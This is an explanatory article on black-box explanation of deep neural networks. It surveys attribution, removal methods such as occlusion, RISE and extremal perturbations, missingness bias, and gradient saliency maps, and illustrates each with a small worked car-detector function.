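# Black-box explanation of deep networks: tracing a decision to its inputs

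## What is a black-box explanation?

A black-box explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output only by how it depends on the input, without describing the computation in between. Most of the work concerns deep neural networks, the models behind present-day image recognition and language systems. Such a network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. A typical explanation ranks parts of the input, such as pixels or words, by how much they affected the output.

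The term "black box" is older than deep learning. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby included a "Black Box theory" in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, for systems that an observer cannot inspect in full. A deep network is an odd case because its owner can inspect every number in it, but the numbers mean little to a human reader. Outsiders cannot inspect the network because the company running it keeps it behind an interface. Much of the confusion in the literature comes from treating these two situations as the same.

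The practical reason for explaining a network's decisions is that good test results can be misleading. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) warns that high accuracy can come from artefacts in the data rather than a proper representation of the problem. For example, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass under them will do well on pictures of cows in fields but fail on a picture of a cow on a beach.

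### Scores, features and baselines

A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training sets the weights. Seen from the outside, the whole network is a single function that turns input numbers into output numbers. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) defines a black box as a map f from a space of inputs to a space of outputs, typically produced by an opaque learning process.

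*Features* are the parts of the input that an explanation scores. They are pixels or larger regions in a photograph, words in a text, and the columns of a table in a loan application. Montavon and colleagues also require that a person be able to understand them. This condition allows pixels and words but excludes the coordinates of a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model.

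An image classifier produces one number per class, the *score* of that class. The scores determine the *decision*, which is usually the class with the highest score. A score can change a lot without changing the decision, so an explanation of the score does not necessarily explain the decision. Authors also differ over which number to explain. Montavon and colleagues use the value just before the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns the raw numbers for all the classes into probabilities that add up to one. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses the probability itself. The probability of "boat" can rise merely because the evidence for "car" has fallen, so the two choices can yield different explanations of the same photograph.

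An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one per feature, giving each feature's contribution to one output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attributions relative to a *baseline*, an input x′ that represents the absence of the features. The paper justifies using a baseline by noting that people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A network has no input that simply means "nothing", so somebody has to choose the baseline. The paper suggests a black image for photographs and an embedding of zeros for text.

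The choice of baseline matters. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call the baseline a "reference" and advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. For white handwritten digits on a black background, an all-black image was an easy choice. DNA has no blank letter, so for DNA sequences they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or a set of shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over the copies.

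A *heatmap* is an attribution for an image, drawn as colours over the pixels. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, found both sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The heatmap for "sheep" covered the white sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" covered the black one. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep. This is a reasonable guess, but the heatmap can't confirm it, because it shows only where the evidence for "cow" is in the picture, not how the network came to treat it as evidence.

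Many methods aim at *completeness*, the property that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. This is useful, and Sundararajan and colleagues think it matters most when somebody uses the score as a quantity, as in setting an insurance premium. But completeness does little to make an explanation right. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues observe in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* that a heatmap can spread the score evenly over every pixel, or assign it all to the first pixel, and still be complete. An explanation also needs *faithfulness*, a match with what the output really depends on, whether or not the result looks plausible to a person. Fong and Vedaldi make this measurable by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts the black box's responses, which is faithful to the extent that its predictions are correct.

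Their rules vary in scope. "Rotating the picture never changes the answer" is a claim about the whole model, and one can test it on any image. A local explanation covers only one input and others close to it. Montavon and colleagues make a similar distinction in their tutorial. One can look for a prototype, an image that represents everything the network classes as a boat, or take a single photograph and look for the features that make the network class it as a boat. A single prototype may represent boats poorly when they come in many forms. A local explanation avoids that problem, but it applies to only one photograph and may not hold for the next. Most methods that trace a decision to its inputs are local.

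### A function small enough to work by hand

Real networks are too large to check an explanation against by eye, so it helps to have a function whose behaviour is plain to see:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃

Each input lies between 0 and 1. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The score F is 1.5 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The decision is "yes" if F is at least 1, so here it is "yes".

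In a simple car detector, inputs x₁ and x₂ might measure how visible each of two headlights is, and x₃ how much road is in the picture. The road contributes at most 0.5, regardless of the headlights. The headlights' contributions are harder to assess because each headlight can replace the other. Once either x₁ or x₂ is 1, the headlight term is at its maximum and the other input can add nothing, although the term is 0 when both inputs are 0.

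Completeness requires the three numbers to add up to 1.5, but it doesn't determine how much credit each headlight gets. If the road gets 0.5, the headlights have 1 to share, and (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all satisfy completeness. A list with one number per feature also has no obvious place for the fact a person would most like to know, which is that either headlight would have been enough.

The first term comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who use the same two-input function to illustrate *saturation*, in which a signal has reached its maximum and further evidence leaves it unchanged. Saturation could easily arise in practice, since photographs and sentences are full of redundant evidence.

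### Functional analysis and decision analysis

Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, divides the field into structural analysis, which visualises what a network's layers have learned; behavioural analysis, which explains decisions; and explainability by design, which builds networks with a legible structure from the start. Behavioural analysis is further divided into *functional analysis*, which treats the whole network as a closed box and looks for the pixels most relevant to a decision, and *decision analysis*, which probes the internal components.

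The survey's functional analysis category includes methods that cover up parts of an image, methods that use gradients, simple models fitted to imitate the network near one input, and if-then rules that specify a part of the input sufficient for the decision. Its decision analysis category includes layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, and some methods that trace a decision to the training examples behind it. Shahroudnejad justifies the second category by arguing that functional methods cannot show which neurons matter.

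Other authors had made much the same distinction earlier. Montavon and colleagues contrast a functional understanding of a model, which characterises its black-box behaviour, with a mechanistic or algorithmic understanding of its inner workings. Fong and Vedaldi separate "what" a network has learned to do (the properties of the map it computes) from "how" it does it (the internal mechanisms that give the map those properties).

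The term "functional analysis" is confusing because it already has other meanings. In mathematics, it is a large field that studies vector spaces, typically spaces of functions, and the operations on them. In philosophy of mind and of biology, it means nearly the opposite of black-box explanation. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* recounts that Robert Cummins used the term in the 1970s for explaining a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities. "Input-output explanation" is a plainer name for what Shahroudnejad means.

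These divisions look similar, but they classify some methods differently. Half of the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues is about layer-wise relevance propagation, which they present as a route to *functional* understanding, while Shahroudnejad's survey puts the same technique under decision analysis. The survey is not quite consistent either. Its introduction links decision analysis to "mathematical derivatives", but its main text puts the derivative-based methods under functional analysis. It is also dated, since the newest methods in its summary table are from 2018. The confusion seems to arise because one label is used in two senses.

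### What a method needs and what it describes

The term "black-box" can describe how much *access* to the model a method needs. At the lowest level of access, a user sees only decisions, such as a label or a yes or no. Some interfaces also return scores. Someone who has the model itself can also compute gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each input changes slightly. The fullest access includes the weights and the activations, which are the values the hidden units take on a given input. A *query-only method* only submits inputs and reads outputs, so it works with decisions or scores.

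The term "black-box" can also indicate whether the finished explanation describes the input-output map or the machinery that computes it. Gradient methods are classified differently depending on which meaning is used. Software normally computes a gradient by working backwards through every layer, which requires access to the model's internals, so Petsiuk and colleagues are right to class these methods as "white-box" by what they need. But the gradient is a property of the map, so Shahroudnejad is also right to count them as functional by what they describe. Someone limited to queries could approximate the gradient by nudging each input a little and dividing the change in score by the size of the nudge, which would take about ten thousand queries for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels.

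| Method | Least access it needs | What it describes | Shahroudnejad's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules for a sufficient part of the input | Decisions | The input-output map | Functional |
| Covering parts of the image | Scores | The input-output map | Functional |
| Gradients | Gradients | The input-output map | Functional |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights and activations | The map as one particular wiring computes it | Decision |

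The last row of the table is based on a test that Sundararajan and colleagues call *implementation invariance*. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, even if they work differently inside. An attribution method passes the test if it always gives identical attributions for two such networks.

The headlight term shows how easily such pairs arise. ReLU(z), a common unit, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One network can compute the term as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and another as x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both equal min(1, x₁ + x₂) everywhere, so no query could distinguish them. But when both headlights are fully visible, the hidden unit outputs 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. A person studying the units would correctly describe two different mechanisms, while an explanation of the map must be the same for both networks.

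Gradients are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, because the chain rule guarantees that multiplying slopes through the hidden units gives the slope of the whole function. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT can give different explanations for two such networks. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, this is because both methods replace slopes with differences over a finite step but still compose them layer by layer, and the chain rule does not hold in general for finite steps. They consider this a defect because training might have produced either network by accident of its starting point. That is a fair complaint if one wants to explain the function, but it has much less force if one wants to explain the particular network that computes it.

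When a paper's title includes "black box", it can mean either that the explanation describes only inputs and outputs or that the method needs no access to the network's internals. Fong and Vedaldi, who use the term in their title, call their method model-agnostic, and its explanations describe only inputs and outputs, identifying a small region of the image whose deletion makes the score drop sharply. But the method finds that region by following the network's gradient to adjust a mask over the image, and Petsiuk and colleagues list it among the methods that need access to the internals.

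For people who work with deployed systems, access to the model tends to be the pressing concern. *TriggerNet* (2025), which describes a system for detecting red palm mites, recommends RISE when gradients are unavailable, as with a model behind a web interface or one compiled only to run forwards. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as the control for explanation methods built for particular network designs, because RISE needs neither gradients nor internal activations. If those methods produce heatmaps no more faithful than the ones RISE produces from queries alone, their access to the model's internals has not improved faithfulness.

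## What happens when parts of the input are removed?

One way to test whether a network relies on part of an input is to remove that part and see how the score changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, link this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", in which an investigator compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. Most image classifiers only accept complete images, so the removed part has to be replaced with something. Removal methods differ in what they replace it with, and in whether they remove parts one at a time or in combination.

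### A sliding grey square

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or just using its surroundings. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated. Plotting the probability for each position of the square produces a heatmap, in which the biggest drops show where the important evidence was. This technique is known as *occlusion*.

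One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a second photograph, the most active group of hidden units responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so anyone who looked only at the most active units would have misjudged the decision. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects, but they showed only three photographs, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

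The square does not have to be grey. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills it with random pixel values. The square's size matters more than its colour. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, they used a 64 by 64 pixel square and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel picture, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 queries.

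Occlusion fails on the car detector from the previous section, F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃. Setting either headlight, x₁ or x₂, to 0 leaves the score at 1.5, while setting the road, x₃, to 0 lowers it to 1. The headlights therefore appear irrelevant, even though removing both lowers the score by 1, twice as much as removing the road.

A bigger square would cover both headlights if they were close together, but it couldn't cover redundant evidence in opposite corners of a photograph without covering nearly everything else. Testing every combination of kept and removed parts is also impractical. Three inputs have only 8 combinations, but a photograph divided into a 7-by-7 grid has 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion.

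### Filling the gap from the surroundings

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, objected to the grey square for a different reason. A grey square is a specific thing to put in a picture, whereas they wanted to know what the network would predict if a part of the picture were unknown. They built on *prediction difference analysis*, a method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008. It replaces the feature with many possible values, gets a prediction for each, and averages the predictions according to how likely each value is:

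p(c | x without xᵢ) = Σ p(xᵢ | the other features) · p(c | the other features, xᵢ)

Here c is the class, and the sum runs over the possible values of feature xᵢ. The first probability is hard to compute because nobody has an exact formula for how likely a pixel value is given the rest of a photograph. The 2008 version avoided the problem by treating features as independent, which is a poor assumption for pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues assumed instead that a pixel depends mostly on its neighbours. For each 10-by-10 patch of pixels, they drew 10 replacement patches from a normal distribution conditioned on the border around the patch inside a 14-by-14 window.

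Zintgraf and colleagues then compared the predictions with and without the patch using the *weight of evidence*, which is the base-2 logarithm of the odds with the patch minus the base-2 logarithm of the odds without it. If removing a patch lowers a probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1, so the weight of evidence is 2. A negative value means that the patch counted against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported "cockatoo" while parts of its body counted against it. They suspect that the network treated the white body as evidence for its second-ranked class, "white wolf".

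If we draw replacements from the surroundings, a patch counts as important only if the network uses it and it can't be easily predicted from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because sampling without regard to the neighbours had highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from the pixels next to them. But it makes the headlight problem worse. If headlights nearly always come in pairs, a good model of car photographs will replace a missing headlight with another headlight, and the network's score won't change.

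The road's value also changes. Suppose that half of all pictures contain a full road and half contain none, regardless of the headlights. Averaging over the two cases gives a score of 1.25, so the road is now worth 0.25 instead of 0.5. Both values are correct, because 0.5 is measured against a picture with no road and 0.25 against not knowing whether there is a road.

The method is slow because it queries the network many times for each image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 46,000 overlapping patches, so 10 samples for each would require roughly 460,000 queries. Even with a graphics processor, Zintgraf and colleagues needed on average 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, three standard classifiers of the time.

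### Averaging over random masks

RISE, the query-only method by Petsiuk and colleagues, removes many parts at once and chooses them at random. It starts with a 7-by-7 grid and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the photograph, blending the edges between cells, and crops it at a random offset. Multiplying the photograph by this mask darkens about half of it. The network scores thousands of these masked copies, and the importance of pixel j is

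S(j) ≈ (1 / (N·p)) · Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(j)

where N is the number of masks, f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) is the score of the photograph under mask i, Mᵢ(j) is that mask's value at pixel j, and p is the average value of a mask, here one half. In other words, each mask gets a weight equal to the score it produced, and the heatmap is the weighted average of the masks. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that, apart from the blended edges, S(j) is simply the mean prediction when pixel j is included.

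The grid is coarse because switching individual pixels on and off can produce speckled images that make the score jump for no good reason, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample. Even so, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and that the heatmaps can still be noisy, especially when the objects in a picture vary in size.

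On the car detector, RISE does detect the headlights' influence, but it scores the road just as highly as each headlight. When headlight x₁ is kept, the headlight term is 1 and the road adds 0.25 on average, so x₁ scores 1.25. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 1.25. When the road, x₃, is kept, it adds 0.5, and at least one headlight remains in three cases out of four, which adds 0.75 on average. So x₃ scores 1.25 as well.

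These numbers add up to 3.75, so they aren't complete in the sense of the previous section, and 1.25 doesn't mean that an input contributed 1.25. An extra input that F ignored altogether would get 1, the average score over all masks. The three-way tie also depends on the fraction of inputs that the masks keep, which the user chose before seeing the photograph. If the masks kept only a quarter of the inputs, each headlight would get about 1.13 and the road 0.94. If they kept three quarters, each headlight would get 1.38 and the road 1.44. With heavier masking, the other headlight is less likely to be there as a backup, so each headlight matters more.

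### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi look for one mask instead of averaging over thousands. In what they call the "deletion game", the aim is to remove as little of the picture as possible while making the score of the class drop as much as possible. A mask m assigns each pixel a number from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept), and the method minimises

λ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m))

The "deletion game" looks for the smallest part of a picture x whose removal lowers the score of class c. A mask m marks the areas to delete, which are blurred, replaced by a constant colour or filled with noise to produce the edited picture Φ(x; m). The search minimises the total amount deleted, multiplied by a penalty λ, plus the score of class c on the edited picture. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest part of the picture that keeps the score high. Both searches use the gradient of the score.

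An unrestricted search finds masks that fool the network. Fong and Vedaldi show one that drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. Both masks made the score collapse, but they reveal little about how the network handles ordinary photographs. To avoid such masks, Fong and Vedaldi learned the mask at a low resolution (28 by 28 for GoogLeNet) and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and shifted the mask by a few random pixels at every step so that it couldn't depend on exact positions. They also preferred blur to constant colours and noise, which create artificial edges more easily. The search took 300 steps.

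One can test the resulting masks by blurring the regions they identify. In a photograph of a truck, another heatmap method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box over the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the learned mask suppressed that probability.

The penalty λ is a weak point, as the car detector shows. Suppose that each input is either kept or deleted. Deleting both headlights adds a penalty of 2λ and leaves a score of 0.5, for a total of 2λ + 0.5. Deleting nothing totals 1.5, and deleting everything totals 3λ. The lowest total comes from deleting nothing if λ is above 0.5 and from deleting everything if it is below 0.5, so no value of λ singles out the two headlights.

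*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) criticises the earlier objective on similar grounds. That objective adds a score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which are not in comparable units, so different weights produce different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi instead fix the area in advance as a fraction *a* of the picture. Among masks of exactly that area that are smooth enough by construction, they look for the one that keeps the score highest. To enforce the area, they sort all the mask values and penalise any departure from a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones.

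They repeat the search for six mask areas between 5% and 80% of the picture, and report the smallest one whose score reaches a chosen threshold, usually the score of the whole photograph. In one example, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. They call such a mask an "extremal perturbation", because no smaller mask in the same family could do as well. This guarantee is weaker in practice, because a gradient search on a deep network is not certain to find the best mask for each area, and only six areas were tried.

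With a fixed area, the car detector's headlights do appear. The method picks the road if it may delete only one input, but picks both headlights if it may delete two, which lowers the score to 0.5. The best pair doesn't include the best single input, so a ranking built up one input at a time would miss that pair. In the preservation version, the smallest set that keeps the full score of 1.5 is the road and one headlight. Either headlight would do, but a reader who saw only the mask might conclude that the other one didn't matter.

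### Three choices behind removal methods

Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods, including those above, can each be defined by three choices: how to remove features, which model output to analyse and how to summarise the results. Because these choices are largely independent, Covert and colleagues also tested more than 60 new combinations. The table applies this scheme to the methods in this section, all of which analyse the model's prediction for one input.

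| Method | How it removes features | How it summarises the results | Result for the car detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed value | Drop when one feature goes | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Prediction difference analysis | Samples based on the surroundings | Drop when one feature goes | 0, 0, 0.25 |
| RISE | Darkening to zero | Mean prediction when a feature stays | 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 |
| Extremal perturbation | Blur | Smallest set that keeps the score | One headlight and the road |

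Differences in the third column account for most of the differences in the last one. The function is the same throughout, and so is the baseline, except in prediction difference analysis. Covert and colleagues list another popular summary, the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features.

The second choice, which output to watch, matters more than it looks in the table. Zintgraf and colleagues explained a network's top three classes for a photograph of an elephant, all of which were kinds of elephant. When they watched the values just before the softmax, the three heatmaps looked alike, because the same features support every kind of elephant. When they watched the final probabilities, the heatmaps differed and showed that the ears separated one kind from the others. The pre-softmax heatmaps therefore explain why the network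 saw an elephant, while the probability heatmaps explain why it chose a particular kind. Other methods measure the model's error instead of its prediction. Some average that error over a whole dataset, which turns a local explanation into a global one.

Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average the network's output over the likely values of the missing features, given the ones that remain. On their view, other methods, such as zeroing or blurring, at best approximate this. The argument is strong if removing a feature means treating it as unknown. It is weaker if the question is how the network would respond to a particular picture without a road, because that picture has no missing information. For photographs, this averaging is also the hardest option to carry out, because it requires a good model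 of what photographs look like.

### When the network reacts to the patch

All of these methods assume that a change in the score comes from removing the feature. But covering part of a photograph with a grey square also adds the square, and the training data may have contained nothing like the resulting picture. The score could fall because the dog's face is gone or because the square looks like something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label as a balloon.

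Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much blacking out parts of an image distorts a network's answers. They divided each of 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They then blacked out more and more patches and recorded the answers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. In their opening example, the network classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. These answers make some sense as descriptions of a grid of black squares.

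Across the whole set, when half of each picture was blacked out at random, the network's answers were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With only a quarter of the picture removed, the answers that had changed were already mostly unrelated to the original ones. The network also changed its answers quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by a loss of evidence. Jain and colleagues call this effect *missingness bias*. They also found it in several other convolutional networks, and when they used average or random colours instead of black.

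They next tested how this affects explanations, mainly with LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the network's scores on randomly masked copies of a picture. They ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the patches that each run ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with one another barely more than random lists did. Switching the fill from black to blue, for example, would give a largely different explanation of the same decision.

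In a further test, Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the network's answer changed. On ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a random ranking, and neither did masks learned with Fong and Vedaldi's method. This result needs careful reading for two reasons. Jain and colleagues ran the mask method with black patches, although Fong and Vedaldi had recommended blur because constant colours cause artefacts. The test itself also blacks out patches, so the network's reaction to black squares could hide a real difference between good and bad rankings. The explanations may therefore have been better than random even though this test did not distinguish them from random ones.

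The problem also affects medical images. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of medical image analysis, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn that covering part of a tissue slide with a solid colour produces something that is not tissue, which distorts the resulting attribution.

### Better ways to leave something out

Blur is the simplest remedy. Jain and colleagues found that it reduces missingness bias in ResNet-50 but doesn't eliminate it. A blurred region also still contains information. The researchers could often guess what was in a photograph even when all of it was blurred, so a small drop in the score might mean only that the network could still recognize the blurred content.

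Another option is to train the network on pictures with missing patches, so that black squares are no longer unusual. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random. Its predictions became much more stable, and LIME's rankings now beat random ones. However, retraining produces a different network, so this method suits somebody who plans to use the retrained version but doesn't explain the decisions of a model already in service.

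A vision transformer allows a cleaner kind of removal. It cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records where the patch was. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can drop the tokens for a region and run the network on the rest, without filling the gap. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a small vision transformer treated this way usually kept its original answer even after losing large parts of the picture. When the answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old. LIME's ranking for this network clearly beat a random ranking and a ranking taken from ResNet-50.

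Some of this improvement comes from the type of network rather than from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches instead, the vision transformer was still affected much less than ResNet-50, although dropping the tokens worked even better. Dropping tokens requires changing how the network runs, so someone who can only submit pictures through an interface can't do it, and it doesn't work on convolutional networks.

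*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) supports the contrast but adds little to the measurements. It shows several masked images that vision transformers still classify correctly after the masked tokens are removed, while ResNet-50 assigns them to plausible but wrong classes. It recommends vision transformers for attribution studies on this basis.

A generative model could also fill in the missing region, so that the network always sees a natural-looking picture. Zintgraf and colleagues did a less ambitious version of this with small patches. Jain and colleagues mention the idea but did not test it, so their results don't show whether it removes missingness bias. Even a perfect generative model would raise the problem of the missing headlight, since the most natural way to complete a car with one headlight is to add the other. The explanation would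 also depend on two models, and either could cause a strange heatmap.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tries to sort the network's reactions after recording them. It takes two versions of an input that differ in one respect, such as the background, reveals both gradually from the same blank start, and records the difference between their scores at each stage. If the complete versions get clearly different scores, earlier differences in the same direction count as "evidence" and those in the opposite direction as "contradiction". If the complete versions score about the same, any earlier difference counts as "fragility".

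In tests on 72 image classifiers, changing only how the pictures were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence part hardly changed, while fragility grew more than fourfold. A large part of what removal methods measure can therefore depend on how the input is removed, even when the network, photographs and feature stay the same.

Not everything labelled fragility is an artefact, though. The car detector scores 1.5 both for the full input and for one that lacks the first headlight, so the final difference is 0. But if all the inputs brighten gradually from 0 to 1, the scores halfway are 1.25 and 0.75. The method would attribute this whole difference to fragility, when it actually arises because the second headlight makes up for the missing one only once it is bright enough. Lei You says that we can't tell from fragility alone what caused it.

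### What the search costs

The amount of computation a removal method needs depends mainly on how many altered inputs the network has to process. The figures below come from different networks and settings, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Work per image |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, as run by Petsiuk and colleagues | 441 queries |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 queries |
| Prediction difference analysis | About 460,000 queries |
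| Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask | 300 gradient steps |
| Extremal perturbations | 1,600 gradient steps for each of six areas |

Researchers often run these methods with fewer queries. In one set of experiments, Lei You allowed 49 queries for occlusion, 256 for RISE and 18 for DECAF. The 256 queries for RISE are a small fraction of the masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used, so such comparisons may understate how well RISE performs. For very large images, even a few thousand queries can be too many, and Innani and colleagues name this as one of the main obstacles to using RISE on pathology slides.

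Current query-only methods use a similar number of queries for a more directed search. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each picture into 64 regions. The standard method, a greedy search, repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most until it has ranked them all. This takes about 4,100 queries. A faster related method, PhaseWin, needs roughly 1,500 to 1,900 on two of their image classifiers, but its rankings are less faithful by their measures.

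Gu and colleagues argue that a greedy search can miss regions that are useful only in combination, much as a one-at-a-time ranking misses the pair of headlights. Their method, TRACE, searches directly for the best set of a given size. It draws random sets of regions, scores them, keeps the best and makes the regions in those sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. Starting the greedy search from the set that TRACE finds reduces the total to around 3,600 or 3,700 queries on the same two classifiers and usually gives slightly better rankings.

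TRACE can stop once it has found the set if the user doesn't need a full ranking. Gu and colleagues tested this on two models that answer questions about pictures, using cases the models had got wrong. Showing the models only the regions TRACE had picked corrected 255 of 270 answers for one model, at about 16 seconds each, and 288 of 300 for the other, at about 22 seconds each.

These repair rates are impressive, but TRACE still fills the removed regions with a baseline image, so the old objection applies. It may apply with more force, because a search that tries many masks and keeps the highest scorer will also favour masks whose shape pushes the network towards the desired answer. Fong and Vedaldi had this problem with the swirls on the cup. Using 64 regions instead of single pixels gives the search much less freedom to find such shapes, but Jain and colleagues found that removing patches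 not much smaller than these could make a network label a flatworm "crossword puzzle".

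## What do gradients say about each input?

Removal methods make large changes to a picture, so the network may react to the patch instead of the missing evidence. A gradient avoids this problem because it measures how the score responds to a change too small to see. It contains one number per input, the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ of the score F when only input xᵢ changes.

### The slope of the score

If a network's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel mattered. A deep network is more complicated than that, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that a weighted sum still approximates it close to any one photograph I₀:

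S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Here S_c is the score of class c, w holds one weight per pixel value, and b is a constant. Simonyan and colleagues plotted the magnitudes of these weights as a heatmap, called a *saliency map*. A colour pixel has three weights, for red, green and blue, and they used the one with the largest magnitude. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, whereas RISE needs thousands of queries.

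"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested its gradient maps by using them to locate objects. It took the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients as a sample of the object and the 30% with the smallest as a sample of the background, used colour to extend the object to its full shape, and drew a box around it. In 46.4% of the test photographs, none of the system's five guesses had both the right label and an accurate box. The winner of that year's ImageNet contest, which was trained on hand-drawn boxes, failed on 29.9%. The result is respectable for a network trained without boxes, though it depended partly on the colour step. A heatmap that finds the object also doesn't necessarily explain the decision, because a network can rely on the background too.

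### Why a slope doesn't explain a score

*Sensitivity analysis* is an older version of the same idea, and scientists have used it in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling. In its common form, it squares each slope to get the relevance of input i:

Rᵢ = (∂F/∂xᵢ)²

Montavon and colleagues show what these numbers explain by adding them up:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = ‖∇F‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at this input and doesn't include the score. For a photograph of a boat, the heatmap therefore shows which pixels would make the picture more or less like a boat if they changed, but not which pixels make it a boat. When Montavon and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits, the heatmaps were scattered and missed the strokes that identify each digit.

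The car detector, F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃, shows the difference. At the input (1, 1, 1), the headlight term is at its ceiling of 1, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5) and the squared slopes are (0, 0, 0.25). Dimming one headlight slightly would not change the score, but the headlights still supply 1 of its 1.5 points.

A common remedy is to multiply each slope by the value of its input. In a weighted sum, an input contributes exactly its weight times its value. Montavon and colleagues show that these products, called *gradient times input*, also add up exactly to the score in deep ReLU networks without biases, which are constants that units add to their weighted sums. In such a network, doubling all the inputs doubles the score. The car detector doesn't have this property because its ceiling is a constant. Halving all three inputs only lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.25. Its gradient times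 input is still (0, 0, 0.5), which leaves 1 point of the score unexplained.

Real networks can be much flatter than this. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes a photograph that a classifier labelled "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input added up to only 0.000046, and the heatmap highlighted irrelevant pixels below a bridge. Dimming the photograph hardly affected the probability until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original.

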